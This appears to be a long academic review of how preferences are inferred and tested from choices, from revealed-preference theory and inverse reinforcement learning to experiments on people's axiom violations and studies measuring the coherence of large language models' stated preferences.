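Even if an agent obeys a theory, its answers may not show exactly what its preferences are. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village. If a researcher only offers her a choice between Rome and chances of Paris below 50%, she will choose Rome every time. Even after a million questions, Rome's utility could be anything from 0.5 to 1, on a scale where the village is 0 and Paris is 1. If the researcher instead starts at 50% and then always asks about the middle of the remaining range, ten questions are enough to find the utility to within a thousandth.

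Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give general conditions under which the preferences that fit a growing set of answers converge on a single preference relation. The conditions require that the options in the questions eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that the researcher eventually ask about every pair of the options used. If the agent maximizes expected utility, the lotteries can all come from one small region of the triangle of lotteries, because the agent's indifference curves have the same slope everywhere.

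The conditions also restrict which preferences the researcher considers. Whenever the agent finds X at least as good as Y, there must be an option very close to X that the agent strictly prefers to some option very close to Y. This excludes a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of ten grains of sugar, because he is indifferent between an unsweetened cup and one with five grains, and also between any two cups very similar to those.

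The set of preferences under consideration must also include the limit of any sequence of its members. Otherwise, more data may not help. Suppose an agent prefers more money to less, and a researcher asks it about amounts between $0 and $1 but never about $0 itself. The answers also fit an agent that likes $0 as much as $1 and dislikes only some tiny amount smaller than any in the questions. As the researcher asks about smaller amounts, the disliked amount can shrink too, so the error about $0 never goes away. In general, whatever the agent's preferences, there is a sequence of preferences that each fit all the answers so far but converge on indifference between everything. The researcher therefore has to narrow the possibilities in advance. Expected utility over a fixed list of prizes is narrow enough, if we exclude complete indifference.

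A similar result holds when the questions are random and the subject sometimes makes mistakes. The subject must be more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, and the random procedure must be able to produce options anywhere in the range. The preferences that disagree with the fewest answers then converge on the subject's own. This is consistent with the result about random prizes because here the list of prizes is fixed and only their probabilities vary. Each prize appears in many questions, so each answer about it limits how we can interpret the others.

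Convergence may be slow, and its speed depends on the theory. Basu and Echenique explain that some number of random questions is enough to predict an agent's further answers with a chosen accuracy and confidence, whichever preference allowed by the theory the agent has, if and only if the theory's VC dimension is finite. The number required grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. Max–min expected utility with three or more states has an infinite VC dimension, so no such number exists for it.

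Recovering a preference relation also doesn't automatically recover a utility function. If u represents an agent's preferences, so do u/2, u/3, u/4 and so on, but these functions converge to zero, which represents indifference between all options. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that scaling the utilities suitably avoids this problem in many models of uncertainty if outcomes are amounts of money and the agent prefers more money to less.

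Finding an expected utility maximizer that fits the data does not show that the agent is one, because preferences that violate expected utility may fit equally well. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, propose a test that addresses this problem for purchases at randomly drawn prices. They calculate how far any pattern of demand that fits the data is likely to be from the agent's true one. If the fitted pattern is further than that from every pattern the theory allows, they reject the theory. The test can be wrong, but more data make errors less likely.

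### Choices that nobody designed

Outside experiments, an agent's own behaviour largely determines which choices it faces. A traveller who avoids airports doesn't reveal how she would choose between two flights. If a committee has cyclic preferences but refuses to deal with salesmen, its choices leave no record of the cycle.

In computer science, inferring what an agent wants from records of its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers usually look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and assume that the agent acts to collect as much reward over time as it can. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that many reward functions typically explain the same behaviour. A function that gives the same reward everywhere explains any behaviour, just as complete indifference fits any list of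 choices. They suggested picking the reward function that makes the observed behaviour look best compared with the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but it may be wrong.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguities that no experiment can remove, such as the units of reward, from those that arise from observing an agent in only one environment. Suppose a mouse always runs to the cheese in the left arm of a maze, and the right arm contains water and a nest. A psychologist cannot tell from recordings of these runs whether the mouse prefers the water or the nest, but can find out by blocking the left arm. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs only a few arrangements to work out the rewards, apart from their scale and zero point.

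The rewards may be ambiguous even in places the agent often visits. Suppose a traveller's trips always end back at home, and we add a bonus for arriving in Rome and an equal penalty for leaving. The total reward for every trip stays the same, so a traveller who maximizes it behaves as before. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for agents that randomize in a particular way, only changes of this kind and changes in places the agent never reaches leave behaviour in a given environment unchanged. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing a similar agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant.

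A reward function that fits an agent's choices perfectly in one environment can therefore fail to predict them in another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a formula that always fits, which sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. If a man catches the number 9 bus most mornings, the formula treats catching that bus as rewarding in itself. If he catches it only to get to work, the formula will wrongly predict that he keeps catching it after his office moves.

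### Options that the observer gets wrong

Observers may also be wrong about which options the agent was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who notices only an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A cheaper bag with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts, although he never chose between the two bags.

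Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors with routes through grids with patches of lava. In one case, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that the person had also considered stopping elsewhere. The person showed the robot a long route through lava. The robot wrongly inferred that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it then performed worse than it would have if it had known which routes the person considered.

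Most of the errors in the random tests did no harm, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan. Errors also provably cancel out on average if mistaking one list of options for another is as likely as the reverse, and the person would choose the same option from both lists. The peanut example doesn't meet the second condition, because the shopper would presumably have bought the cheaper bag if he had seen it. The errors were worst when the robot's list included the best option and the person's did not, and each list also contained options missing from the other. If the person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can at least detect the mistake.

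All these methods also assume that we know how the agent gets from what it wants to what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and show that any reward function then fits any behaviour. For example, a chess player who usually wins but makes some mistakes may want to win and be good but imperfect at chess. He may instead want to lose and be so bad at losing that he usually wins, or he may want nothing and just make those moves.

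Watching him play more games would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same moves in every position. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a program for "wants to lose and always does the opposite of what he should" is hardly longer than one for "wants to win", and that the explanation in which he wants nothing is probably simpler than both. Their argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. They conclude that the observer has to assume something about what the agent wants or how rational it is, and that this assumption can't come from the observations. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

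### Traps and ordinary choices

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by writing their own questions, but the questions that test a theory best are often ones that people seldom face. Suppose someone violates independence whenever she gets a pair of questions like Allais's, but only one in 10,000 pairs of choices in her daily life is of this kind. In an experiment that uses only Allais's questions, she will violate the axiom every time. A random sample of 100 pairs of her everyday choices has a 99% chance of containing no violation. So expected utility may predict her everyday choices very well, even though it is false of her.

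A model that predicts everyday choices well may fail on unusual ones. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, study how to predict a shopper's purchases from past ones, which is harder than finding some utility function that fits the past purchases. They show how many purchases are enough for certain simple kinds of utility function. But their guarantee covers only future prices and budgets drawn from the same distribution as the past ones. A shop that learned its customers' preferences at normal prices could be badly wrong about what they would buy in a shortage.

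The right questions to ask depend on the claim being tested. Testing whether an agent approximately maximizes expected utility in its usual work requires a representative sample of that work, with enough recurring outcomes that the answers could conflict. The lists of outcomes that researchers ask language models to compare must meet the same requirements. A representative sample is unsuitable for testing whether anyone could exploit the agent with a money pump, because an exploiter would look for the rare offers on which the agent's preferences conflict.

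## Tests on people, whose choices contain errors

A person with perfectly consistent preferences can still misread a price, click slightly off target or lose interest halfway through an experiment, and an exact test counts every such slip as a refutation. In the experiment behind *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo and colleagues had 168 students make 50 purchases each, and only 27 never contradicted themselves. Utility theory may still help explain the choices of the other 141, so researchers measure how far a person's choices are from consistency, or build chance into the theory and test its predictions about how often people choose each option.

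### The cost of a contradiction

Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and a shopper spends $10 on four coffees and two teas. The next day coffee costs $1 and tea $2, and she spends $10 on two coffees and four teas. On each day the other day's bundle would have cost only $8, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. These purchases violate GARP, Afriat's condition for choices to fit a utility function.

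Afriat also proposed a way to measure the size of such a violation, the critical cost-efficiency index. We compare each purchase only with bundles that would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. If *e* is 0.9, the limit is $9, and the contradiction remains because the other bundle costs less than that. If *e* is 0.8, the limit is $8, which is the price of the other bundle. Each bundle is then revealed only to be at least as good as the other, which is possible if she is indifferent between them. Her index is therefore 0.8.

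One minus the index is the share of her budget she wasted, here a fifth. No utility function makes the waste smaller. If she likes the two bundles equally, she could have done as well for $8 on either day. If she prefers the first bundle, her first purchase may have been perfect, but on the second day she could have spent $8 on something better than what she bought. The index reflects the most wasteful purchase, under whichever utility function makes that waste smallest, so one bad slip among fifty purchases can lower it a lot. An index that the economist Hal Varian proposed in 1990 is less sensitive to single slips but much harder to compute.

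### What random choices would score

We can't tell whether a score is good without knowing how well random choices would score. Suppose the shopper picks a random point on each day's budget line. She contradicts herself only if she buys more than 3⅓ coffees on the first day and more than 3⅓ teas on the second. Each has a probability of 1/3, so she gets a perfect score eight times out of nine.

The economist Stephen Bronars suggested this benchmark in 1987. The power of a test is the probability that random choices fail it, which is only 1/9 for these two budgets but much higher for fifty budgets that cross in many places. Reinhard Selten's index of predictive success subtracts the pass rate of random choices from that of real people, so a theory doesn't score well merely because most choices satisfy it. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) applies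 both measures to an experiment in which people repeatedly divided money between two assets. At a threshold of 0.9, more than 80% of the subjects fitted some utility function, and more than half of those also fitted expected utility. The second result is a substantial success for expected utility, because random choices that satisfy GARP almost never fit it.

But this is a success only compared with the alternative that people maximize some arbitrary utility function. Dembo and colleagues used a tougher benchmark, simulating subjects whose choices were random but always fitted some utility function that respects stochastic dominance, meaning it favours higher chances of better outcomes. With two assets, more than 80% of these simulated subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility, although the simulation did not make them maximize it. With three assets, just over 20% scored that high. Experiments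 with two assets therefore do little to distinguish expected utility from its main rivals, which also respect dominance.

### Fifty budgets and three equally likely states

For this reason, their own experiment used three assets. One of three equally likely states would occur, and each asset paid out in only one of them. In each of 50 rounds, a computer drew prices at random and the student picked a point on a graph of the combinations she could afford. At the end, the computer selected one round to determine her payment.

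Some students followed recognizable rules, though most students' patterns were less clear. One student nearly always bought equal amounts of all three assets, as an extremely risk-averse person would. Another put almost everything into the cheapest asset, which fits indifference to risk. A third student spent about the same sum on each asset, as someone with logarithmic utility would.

Each student received three scores. The first measures how closely her choices fit any utility function that increases with the payouts. The second also requires the function to respect stochastic dominance. Because the states are equally likely, this means only the amounts matter, not which state they come in. For example, suppose there are two states, and someone buys one unit of one asset at $1 and two units of another at $2 each, spending $5. Swapping the quantities would have given her the same lottery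 for $4, so she wasted money whatever her attitude to risk. The third score requires expected utility.

| Choices must fit | Students scoring above 0.95 | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 63.1% | 0.968 |
| One that respects stochastic dominance | 28.0% | 0.898 |
| Expected utility | 16.1% | 0.874 |

Most of the theories economists developed to explain Allais's choices, such as rank-dependent utility, give up independence but keep completeness, transitivity and dominance. None of those theories can score higher than the second row, so at the 0.95 threshold they could account for at most 11.9% of the students beyond those who fit expected utility. But 72% of the students fail the requirements that these theories share with expected utility. For 65 of the 168 students, dropping independence doesn't improve the score. Dembo and colleagues conclude that violations of independence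 are small compared with violations of the more basic axioms.

This conclusion is about how well theories describe behaviour, and it doesn't imply that people reject dominance or transitivity. Suppose a student tries to maximize expected utility but clicks carelessly. Her slips lower her score for dominance and are also the main reason her score for expected utility is low, so the gap between the two scores is small. She would seem to have trouble mainly with dominance, even though she was only careless.

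There is some evidence that the students' choices were closer to expected utility than respect for dominance alone would explain. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who had the same dominance scores as the students but otherwise chose at random. Among subjects with dominance scores above 0.95, the shortfall from perfect dominance exceeded the additional shortfall from expected utility for 65.5% of the real subjects but only 4.2% of the simulated ones.

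The result is also compatible with frequent violations of independence on Allais's own questions, because the budgets were random rather than designed to elicit violations. Dembo and colleagues cite a review of 81 experiments by Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko, which calls the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The paradox is most likely to appear when some probabilities are small or when the prizes are large and hypothetical. In this experiment, every state had a probability of 1/3 and the payments were real.

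### When the odds are unknown

A sequel, *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), applied the same method to 154 people from an earlier experiment by David Ahn and colleagues. The second state had a known probability of 1/3, and the first and third shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, like the black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the asset with known odds costs more than the cheaper of the two uncertain assets, but someone still buys more of the asset with known odds. Suppose they do the same when the prices of the two uncertain assets are swapped. No single assignment of probabilities can explain both purchases, as with the bets on Ellsberg's urn.

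The distribution of scores for expected utility was statistically indistinguishable whether or not people knew the odds, although one might expect a worse fit when the odds are unknown. The same was true of the scores for utility maximization in general.

However, theories of aversion to unknown odds had more room to improve on expected utility than theories without independence had in the first study. Only 28.6% of the subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility, but 68.2% did for a broad class of utility functions that respect dominance as far as the known odds allow and treat the two uncertain states alike. Max–min expected utility belongs to this class when its set of probabilities treats those states alike. The researchers also tested a model in which the agent puts a fixed weight on the worse of the two uncertain payouts and the rest on the better one. This model fitted 42.9% of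 the subjects better than a theory that assumes equal odds and requires only dominance, and 44.8% worse. If we use whichever of the two fits each person better, 50.0% score above 0.9. The best-fitting weight on the worse payout was usually only a little above one half, which suggests that aversion to unknown odds was mild.

For 51.9% of the subjects, moving from expected utility to the broad class improved the score by more than the shortfall that remained. In the first study, the corresponding figure was only about 15%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the class in the second study is more permissive and would fit any data better. To check whether this permissiveness alone explained the improvement, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but respected dominance under equal odds to the same degree as the real subjects. Broadening the class helped the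 simulated subjects less than the real ones, so at least part of the improvement comes from how people respond to unknown odds.

### Choices that vary by chance

An efficiency score measures errors without explaining them, whereas a random utility model includes variation in choices as part of the theory. In choices13k, each subject answered every question five times. By Lim and Strzalecki's counts, fewer than half of the 4,741 subjects gave the same answer all five times on two or more questions. A theory of such people should predict how often they choose each option.

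One version, random expected utility, assumes that a person maximizes the expected value of a utility function drawn at random for each choice. The model can also describe a population whose members have different utility functions. Under both readings, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must leave the choice frequencies unchanged, because every utility function ranks the mixtures the way it ranks the originals. In a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, only 20% of subjects preferred an 80% chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds to 3,000 for certain, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Mixing each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing gives the second pair, so no distribution of utility functions fits both frequencies.

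Three questions can conflict with the model even if no two of them do. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers $1 million for certain to a 50% chance of $3 million, and a 20% chance of $3 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, must prefer nothing to $3 million. Suppose 60% of a group make the first choice and 55% make the second. These add up to 115%, so under random expected utility at least 15% must have a utility function that fits both choices, and must therefore prefer nothing to $3 million. Lim and Strzalecki prove that conditions of this kind are sufficient for up to four questions, but not for more.

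### Noise that looks like Allais's paradox

Economists often use a different model, in which a person has one fixed utility function but adds a random error to the expected utility of each lottery before comparing them. In this model, the person's choices can violate independence even though their underlying preferences obey it.

Suppose a woman's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for 3,000 pounds and 1.1 for 4,000 pounds. In the first question, the certain 3,000 pounds has an expected utility of 1 and the 80% chance of 4,000 has 0.88, a difference of 0.12. In the second question, the expected utilities are 0.25 and 0.22, a difference of 0.03. She prefers the safer lottery both times, but errors of the same size reverse her choice more often when the difference is smaller. With logit noise, a common type, and errors of a suitable size, she picks the riskier lottery 12% of the time in the first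 question and 38% in the second.

If the errors are independent, she has a 33% chance of picking the safer lottery first and the riskier one second, as in Allais's paradox, and only a 7% chance of the opposite pattern. An experimenter who counted the two patterns in a group of such people would see what looks like a systematic violation of the independence axiom.

Noise of this kind pulls choice frequencies towards one half but never past it, so someone who prefers the safer lottery will still pick it most of the time in both questions. It therefore cannot explain the jump from 20% to 65% in Kahneman and Tversky's data if everyone has the same utility function. But many reported violations are smaller, and for those noise is a serious confound.

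Lim and Strzalecki remove it by making the difference in expected utility the same in both questions. They keep the second question but replace the riskier lottery in the first with a 20% chance of 4,000, a 75% chance of 3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. In both questions, moving from the safer lottery to the riskier one now shifts 25 percentage points of probability away from 3,000, 20 of them to 4,000 and 5 to nothing. For the woman in the example, the new lottery has an expected utility of 0.97, which is 0.03 less than the certain 3,000. She will therefore pick the riskier lottery 38% of the time in both questions.

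If the frequencies still differ by more than sampling error, neither expected utility with this kind of noise nor random expected utility can explain the difference. Equal frequencies do not establish expected utility, since some other theories may agree with it on these two questions. The test also assumes that errors have the same distribution in both questions. That may be false, because the three-outcome lottery in the new first question is harder to evaluate. In 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues proposed another solution, asking people what guaranteed sum they find as good as each lottery.

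### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Testing transitivity also requires inferring preferences from variable choices. In a 1969 experiment, Tversky offered people choices between gambles from a series in which the prize rose slightly as the chance of winning fell slightly. Some people usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, because the chances looked almost the same, but usually chose the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series. If a person prefers whichever option she chooses more often, these preferences are cyclic.

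Michel Regenwetter and colleagues objected in 2011 that majorities can form a cycle even when every choice comes from a transitive ranking. This can happen within one person as well as in a group like the committee of three. Suppose a traveller's mood varies, and she is equally likely to have any of the committee members' three rankings when someone asks her. She then chooses Paris over Rome two-thirds of the time, and likewise Rome over the village and the village over Paris, even though her preferences are transitive at every moment.

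Varying moods cannot explain every cycle. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices, so a mixture of such rankings can't produce frequencies that add up to more than 2. If she made each choice 80% of the time, the frequencies would add up to 2.4. Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data and later studies against conditions like this one, and concluded that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with transitive preferences.

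That does not show that people's preferences are transitive, because a mixture of rankings is a flexible model that is hard to refute. Other experiments have found cycles that regret theory predicts. According to regret theory, people care about how an outcome compares with what they would have got from the other option, which can make their preferences cyclic. But Dembo and colleagues mention a 1998 study that also found cycles the theory does not predict.

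Their own data do not support theories that drop only the transitivity axiom. Every student who violated GARP made at least one pair of purchases that directly contradicted each other, like the shopper's two bundles. A person with complete but cyclic preferences who always wants more would make such a pair only by mistake, because she would have to strictly prefer each bundle to the other. In the follow-up paper, Dembo and colleagues attribute these pairs to incomplete preferences, but mistakes would also explain them.

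### Whether people accept the axioms

All this evidence bears on whether the axioms describe how people choose, not on whether people should follow them. When Allais questioned Savage in 1952, Savage's choices violated one of his own axioms. He decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people react as Savage did. They showed 110 people six rules, including transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance, and asked whether they wanted each rule used to make a choice for them or preferred to choose themselves. The subjects then chose between lotteries that had led people to violate the rules in earlier experiments. When a subject broke a rule she had adopted, the experimenters showed her the rule and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything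 as it was. Any of these decisions might determine her payment.

About 85% of the subjects adopted each rule. To check whether they would agree to anything, the experimenters also offered rules that reversed the originals, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C instead of A". Only about 10% adopted those. But people who had adopted a rule did not follow it more often than the others. They broke it 30% of the time and the others 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people saw that their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

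Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the subjects' own standards, but they don't claim that violations are mistakes in general. In a shorter online experiment, people who did worse on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit independence. Their original choices may have been careless, or they may have deferred to the rule without being convinced.

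Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the design favoured the axioms. The absurd reversed rules could make the real ones look good by comparison, and abstract diagrams hide the reasons someone might have for breaking a rule. One of their choice problems shows such a reason:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
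|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so dominance requires choosing the first. But someone who chooses the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30, and she may choose the second to avoid that regret. In an earlier experiment with payouts of £10 and £3 instead of €30 and €9, 42% of people chose the dominated lottery.

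Herweg and colleagues left out the reversed rules, displayed the lotteries in this format and let everyone reconsider all their decisions, including people who had not adopted the axiom. They counted a violation as intentional if the person kept it and did not endorse the axiom in the end, and as a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the axiom in the end. Nearly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance. They could classify only about half of their subjects, and 52% of those intentionally violated at least one axiom. The researchers chose lotteries that were likely to provoke regret, so these figures do not show how often people would defend their violations in ordinary life.

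The original data may also support a narrower conclusion than the total of 47% suggests. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the experiment and ran a new one with 451 people. They found that people want to follow the axioms, but see violations as mistakes only for transitivity and for the rule that someone who chooses X from X, Y and Z must also choose X from X and Y. They found no evidence that people see violations of independence or dominance as mistakes. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

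These experiments therefore give more support to transitivity than to independence as a norm that people accept on reflection. Such acceptance is only indirect evidence about what rationality requires, since people could be wrong about which rules are good. The experiments did not test completeness, because subjects always had to pick one of the lotteries.

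## Tests on large language models

A large language model is a program that developers train to predict how a text continues, and then usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. In some ways it is easier to study than a person. It does not get tired, and it can answer each question without seeing its earlier answers. If its developer has published its parameters, a researcher can compute the probability of each answer instead of asking the question many times. But a model trained on a great deal of text about what people want might give consistent answers without wanting anything itself, so researchers also have to check whether its answers predict its other behavior.

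### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known study is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times, also swapped the order of the options, and counted how often the model chose each outcome. They tested 23 models, the most capable from 2024.

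They then fitted a random utility model to the counts. Each outcome's utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². If the draws for x and y are independent, the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(1) = 84% of cases.

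| What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| How consistently a model picks the same outcome from a pair, in both orders | More consistently in larger models |
| Cycles among three randomly chosen outcomes | Under 1% in the largest models |
| Share of held-out choices that the fitted utilities predict | Higher in larger models |
| Gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility | Smaller in more capable models |
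| Share of free-text answers that name the option with the highest fitted utility | Over 60% in the largest models |

Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 25% of triads, so the largest models are not answering at random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that larger models have more coherent ones.

### Which axiom each measure tests

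Mazeika and colleagues treat consistent choice as a sign of completeness, but a model can have either without the other. A model that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences but would look as indecisive as possible. A model with a preferential gap between every two outcomes would look perfectly decisive if it always chose the outcome that comes first alphabetically. Since the model has to answer "A" or "B", its answers cannot show a gap.

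The cycle rate does test transitivity, but random triads are an easy test when the outcomes differ so much. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equally large grades, from terrible to wonderful, and chooses at random between outcomes of the same grade. A cycle can then arise only if all three outcomes share a grade, which happens in about 4% of triads. A quarter of those triads will be cyclic, so the overall rate is just under 1%. The largest models therefore rank outcomes at least about this well, but a rate below 1% does not show that they have a precise utility for each outcome.

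High accuracy on held-out pairs is evidence of a stable order, but the order could be coarse, since the five-grade model would agree with its best-fitting ranking on about 90% of random pairs. Accuracy on these pairs can't show whether the model satisfies independence, because the options are single outcomes and not lotteries. The fitted means of two outcomes are far apart if the model almost always chooses the same one. These means aren't von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which depend on the odds at which an agent would gamble.

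After a random start, the procedure mostly asks about outcomes whose fitted utilities are close together and which have appeared in few questions so far. This finds a ranking efficiently if there is one, but it can easily miss cycles like those in Tversky's experiment, which depended on comparisons between the two ends of a series.

The comparison with expected utility comes closest to testing independence. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were a single outcome. The fitting did not force this utility to equal the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities, so it is informative that the two were closer in more capable models. They found the same trend for uncertain events without stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028.

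However, a small average error doesn't rule out violations of independence. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the expected utilities in each of Allais's two questions differ by only 0.005. A model could give Allais's answers even if the fitted utility of every lottery were within a hundredth of its expected utility. Detecting such violations would require asking the model Allais's questions or similar ones.

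The free-text questions test whether the fitted utilities predict answers in a format they were not fitted to, rather than whether the model satisfies an axiom. One asks which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The prediction is correct if the model names the painting with the highest fitted utility. A correct prediction is a useful result, though the model is still only answering a hypothetical question.

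Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this exchange rate by fitting a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. With a = 0.1, a difference of 0.23 in b gives a rate of about ten to one. A slight preference for one country can therefore produce such a rate if the model's utilities hardly change with the number of lives.

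### Wording and option order

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording of the questions affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and put long records of software work before the question. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed strongly correlated across all these changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that robustness checks in this field cover only incidental changes to the prompt. They argue that deployment context can reshape a model's preferences.

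Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, retested the claim by systematically varying the forced choices. Slides of the same title from their research group, MINT, give an example of incoherence in which a model prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. Ajayi et al. conclude that earlier work may have overstated how coherent the models are, although models that had time to reason were less incoherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites this result and calls the strength of the original finding contested.

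The student with two careers could produce the same cycle when forced to choose, if A+ is a slightly improved A. If a model's answers express its preferences, a model that produces the cycle cannot have preferences that are both complete and transitive. But the cycle may come from a preferential gap rather than a cyclic preference.

Option order affects the answers more than spelling does. In some pairs, a model answers "A" whichever outcome "A" stands for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In their example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when the options are a car and $3,000. In both orders, it chooses the money if the sum is $10,000 and the car if the sum is $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns an "always A" pair into a 50–50 pair, and the utility model then predicts held-out choices much better.

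The example shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on more than position, but it does not show that the model is indifferent. Raising the sum slightly, to $3,100, would help test this. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders, a preferential gap would explain its answers better than indifference would.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found order effects that are harder to dismiss as ties. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two violations of moral principles was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including loyalty and sanctity. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

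In 60% of the sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely answer to every question. In 13%, the model also gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90%. A random mixture of rankings fitted only 22% of the sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

The 60% figure is far above chance, since coin tosses would fit some ranking of seven principles in only about one set in 400. But a bias towards the first option can also look like a ranking. If a researcher takes every pair from a fixed list and puts the earlier principle first, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce the list's order, and it will produce the opposite ranking when the options are swapped. Something close to this happened with the model Grok, which in one set rated one violation the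 worst of the seven with the options in one order and the second-least bad when they were swapped.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a random mixture of rankings. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Averaging over the two orders makes sense if a position bias merely distorts an underlying preference. But the averaged ranking isn't a reliable guide to what a model will do in one conversation, where the options come in one order. These models answered without reasoning first, so the problem may be less severe for models that reason.

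### Testing the axioms directly

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and let the models answer "Indifferent" as well as "A" or "B". Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. Some of the tests provide stronger evidence than others.

- For completeness, a model had to give the same answer when the options changed places, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. This detects order effects. A model with a gap could pass by answering "Indifferent" both times, because no permitted answer meant "I cannot compare these".
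- For transitivity, it compared all three pairs in a triple, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent and telling the truth when someone will die as a result. This is a genuine test of the axiom.
- For continuity, it chose between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rose in steps of 5 percentage points. It passed if it switched only once. An agent that switched only when $30 became certain would also pass, although it violates continuity.
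- For independence, it compared two lotteries before and after the researchers mixed both with a third.

In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt also told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model that follows that instruction and calculates correctly will pass, whatever its own preferences. These scores therefore measure arithmetic and instruction-following more than preferences.

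Another part of the study used no such instruction. When the small model Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum. An agent that always chooses the larger average payout satisfies all four axioms, but few people choose this way. Perhaps the model answers such questions as if they were exercises with a correct answer.

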